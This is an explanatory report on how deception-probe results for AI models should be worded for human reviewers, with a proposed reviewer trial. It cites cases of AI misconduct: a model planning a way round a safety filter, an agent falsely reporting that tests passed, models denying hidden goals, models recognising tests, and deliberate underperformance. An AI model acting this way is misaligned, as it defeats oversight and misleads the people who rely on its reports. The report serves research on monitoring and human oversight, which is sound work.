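"Evidence" means that experiments with other detectors or alarms suggest such information helps people decide. "Inference" means that probe research shows why the information matters, but no experiment shows that giving it to reviewers improves their decisions. Nobody has tested any of these lines on people who review deception probes.

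A report should state the probe's target first, because the name of a signal can suggest more than the signal shows. In one episode from the Mythos Preview card, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for secrecy and policy violation became active, but the descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A reviewer who saw only the word "secrecy" could easily have assumed that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

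The score appears as a count because a reader could mistake "99.8th percentile" for a 99.8% chance of lying. The report includes error rates because people in the game-show experiment relied less on poor AI advice once they knew how often it was right. But in Du and colleagues' drone experiment, people who knew only the detection rates did worst, so the next line gives the share of flags that are right. It uses counts, which more people understand than percentages. The recommendation to list several base rates is an inference, and a team that has investigated a random sample of its own flags should replace the list with the share it found to be right.

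The line about the meaning of a flag describes an average flag, but this reply scored well above the threshold, so its own chance of being a lie is probably higher. Suppose that 80 of the 200 lies scored at least 0.97. A score that high would then be 200 times as common among lies as among honest reports, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of a lie would be about 17%. But this estimate depends on just four honest reports that scored that high. The true share of honest reports that do so could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%, which puts the chance of a lie between 7% and 42%. The average for all flags is less specific to this reply but much better supported.

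How closely a case resembles the probe's tests matters because error rates often don't carry over to different cases. Cooney and colleagues found this when they moved from lies a model was prompted to tell to lies it was trained to tell. They also cite earlier work in which probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It's less clear how reviewers will respond to a warning about a poor match, since the warnings in the puzzle experiment helped only when they appeared on the wrong moves.

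A reviewer in a hurry could use the list of known false flags as an excuse to dismiss a correct flag. The list is accurate, since the Apollo team and Anthropic both found that signals fire on text that only discusses a concept, but a trial should check whether reviewers misuse it in this way.

The last line may be the best supported, because students in the simulated chemical plant rarely ignored unreliable alarms when they could check them. The line also mentions the agent's log because rerunning the tests shows only whether the report was false.

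### When the probe raises no flag

The matching text for an unflagged reply should not use "honest", "clear" or a green tick. It could read:

> The probe did not flag this reply. In tests, it missed 54 of 200 lies of this kind (27%). If 10 in 100 replies are lies, about 3 in 100 unflagged replies are lies. Nobody has tested the probe on statements that are true but misleading. This reply still needs the checks you would do without a probe.

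The text uses a high base rate because if only 1 in 1,000 reports were deceptive, almost every unflagged report would be honest even if the probe caught nothing. One reason to give the number of misses first is that some polygraph officials believed a pass "clears" an employee, though no experiment has tested this order on reviewers.

If the probe didn't run, or gave no reliable reading, the report should use different words, such as "not assessed".

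### A claim about a whole model

Claims about whole models reach the most people and are the easiest to overstate. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the "best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date". thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter post about the model's system card, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers. He argues that Anthropic could truthfully have claimed only "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks", since a capable model can work out what its examiners want to see. An Anthropic employee, also quoted in the post, replies that the card was fairly clear about the limits of its methods.

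Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is closer to the wording that Yudkowsky preferred. It states that the model has the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, so a reader knows which test the claim depends on. METR, an outside evaluator, also tested the model, but METR (2026) states that its summary does not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks over ten business days. A reader of the announcement might still conclude that METR had confirmed the alignment result, because the announcement mentions testing by METR and other outside evaluators in the sentence just before its first claim about the audit. METR also discloses that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved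 it.

Statements of what a test covered are short but easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview needed a clarification three days after publication that attempts to defeat the monitoring system had covered only one key component.

A report on an invented model M could combine these elements:

> We asked model M 400 questions about hidden goals, and it denied having any. The probe flagged 5 of the denials and 4 of 400 honest answers to similar questions. On eight other models we had trained to deny a hidden goal, the probe caught between 5% and 94% of the lies. This result is evidence against hidden goals of the kinds the probe can detect, but it does not show that M has none. We tested an early version of M, in English, through a paid account. M may have recognised the questions as a test. M's developer carried out this work, and nobody outside the company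 has checked it.

The range from 5% to 94% comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on eight organisms. It helps a reader see how much five flags can rule out. If M lied in all 400 denials and the probe caught even 5% of the lies, it would flag about 20, so five flags are too few to fit that case. But their probe flagged only 2% of the denials that the Bird Labs organism gave to free-tier users. At that rate, 400 false denials would produce about eight flags, and chance could easily reduce that to five.

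The report mentions the version, the account and the test because each can change the result. Cooney and colleagues name a model's awareness of being tested as one of the main obstacles to confident claims about its beliefs, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. The number of questions also matters. For Mythos 5.1, a grader model rated none of 300 transcripts from cybersecurity tests above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance. Even if the grader missed nothing, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

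### Layers for different readers

A team that receives 1,072 flags can't read seven items about each one. At two minutes per report, that would take about 36 hours, whereas reading one ten-second line per flag would take about three hours. The full text can still be available, as long as each reader first sees the part that bears on their decision.

| Reader | Decision | What they see first | What they can open |
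|---|---|---|---|
| Triage staff | whether to check a reply, and how soon | "Possible false claim that tests passed. 7 of the last 100 flags we checked were right. Rerun the tests (ten minutes)." | the full report |
| Investigators | whether the agent lied | the transcript and the full report | token scores, and ranges for the error rates |
| Release decision-makers | whether to accept a claim about the model | the text about the whole model | results for each test model, and the number of flags nobody has reviewed |

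The ranges can go in the second layer because they rarely change what a triage worker should do. In the sample report, the false-positive rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this means about 5% to 10% of flags are right, and even the low end is well above the 2% that justifies an investigation.

The case for layering is an inference, and there is some evidence against relying on it too much. People reading climate reports opened a linked table of definitions only about one time in eight, so most readers may never open the second layer. The first layer should therefore contain anything that could change what the reader does. If a case is unlike the tests, the triage line should read "We have not tested the probe on this kind of task" instead of giving the count. For release decisions, the first layer should include the probe's worst result as well as its best,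 to avoid the fault that Simula found in system cards.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act also addresses over-reliance on automated output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act emphasizes this awareness for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

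The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These are, broadly, safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, and systems for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. The list covers polygraphs and similar tools for police and migration authorities, so an AI lie detector used on people in those settings is normally high-risk. A probe that monitors a coding agent is not on the list. If a company used a language model to screen job applicants and gave its staff probe scores to help them supervise it, Article 14 would apply to the screening system, and probably to how the scores were presented.

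A warning such as "Do not over-rely on this score" may not meet this requirement, because readers can know about a bias and still fail to avoid it. To find out whether a report prevents overtrust, a developer has to observe what its readers do.

### A trial with reviewers

A trial could compare the bare verdict with the layered report by randomly assigning each reviewer to one of the two formats. Software engineers would be suitable reviewers because they can judge a coding agent's work and are easier to recruit than specialist auditors. A third group could review the same transcripts without any probe output, which would show whether either format is better than no probe.

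Each reviewer gets 120 transcripts over two days, and the researchers know whether each one contains deception. The researchers should use replies that a real probe flagged or missed, instead of attaching flags to honest replies at random. A real probe's false flags have causes, such as talk of fraud, and those causes may make the flags more or less convincing to a reviewer.

| Transcripts | Number for each reviewer | Error to count |
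|---|---|---|
| Flagged lies | 6 | dismissing the flag without a check |
| Flagged honest replies | 54 | calling the reply a lie without a check |
| Unflagged lies | 1 | accepting the reply without a check |
| Unflagged honest replies | 59 | calling the reply a lie without a check |

One flag in ten is correct, close to the 7 in 100 in the example. Unflagged lies are much more common in the trial than they would be in real use, because otherwise most reviewers would never see one. As a result, the trial will probably underestimate how often people overlook them. The figures in the layered report must match the trial's mix of cases, or reviewers would score worse for trusting them.

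A check takes two minutes and always reveals whether the agent lied, but reviewers could spend that time on other paid work. If a missed lie costs them as much as 50 checks, the best policy is to check every flagged reply (10% are lies) and skip the unflagged ones (1.7%), unless the transcript itself is suspicious. Researchers should also compare reviewers' total earnings under each format, because reviewers who were frightened into checking everything would catch every lie but earn less than if they had followed the best policy.

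Reviewers should learn whether a reply was a lie only if they check it, as they would at work. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half of each group could also see a summary of how many flags had been right and how many lies the probe had missed. This would test whether regular audits correct the impression that unflagged replies are safe. The formats could still be compared because half of every group would see the summary.

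The sample size depends on the comparison that matters most. Suppose that it is the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss without a check, and that the researchers expect 40% with the bare verdict and want to detect a fall to 25% with the layered report. The number of independent decisions needed for each format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.25. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive result to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 149.

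Six decisions by one person are not independent, since someone who dismisses one flag will probably dismiss others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. The sharp differences between students in the first chemical-plant experiment suggest a ρ of about 0.4, so with m = 6 the multiplier is 3. The trial then needs 447 decisions for each format, or 75 reviewers who each judge six flagged lies. To allow for one in ten dropping out, the researchers should recruit 84 reviewers for each format.

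Few organisations could find that many specialists in auditing AI models. With ten auditors per format, the same trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points. A trial on denials of hidden goals would also need a different task, because reviewers can't quickly check whether a denial is true. Researchers could show auditors denials from model organisms, ask for the probability that each one is a lie, and compare the formats by Brier score.
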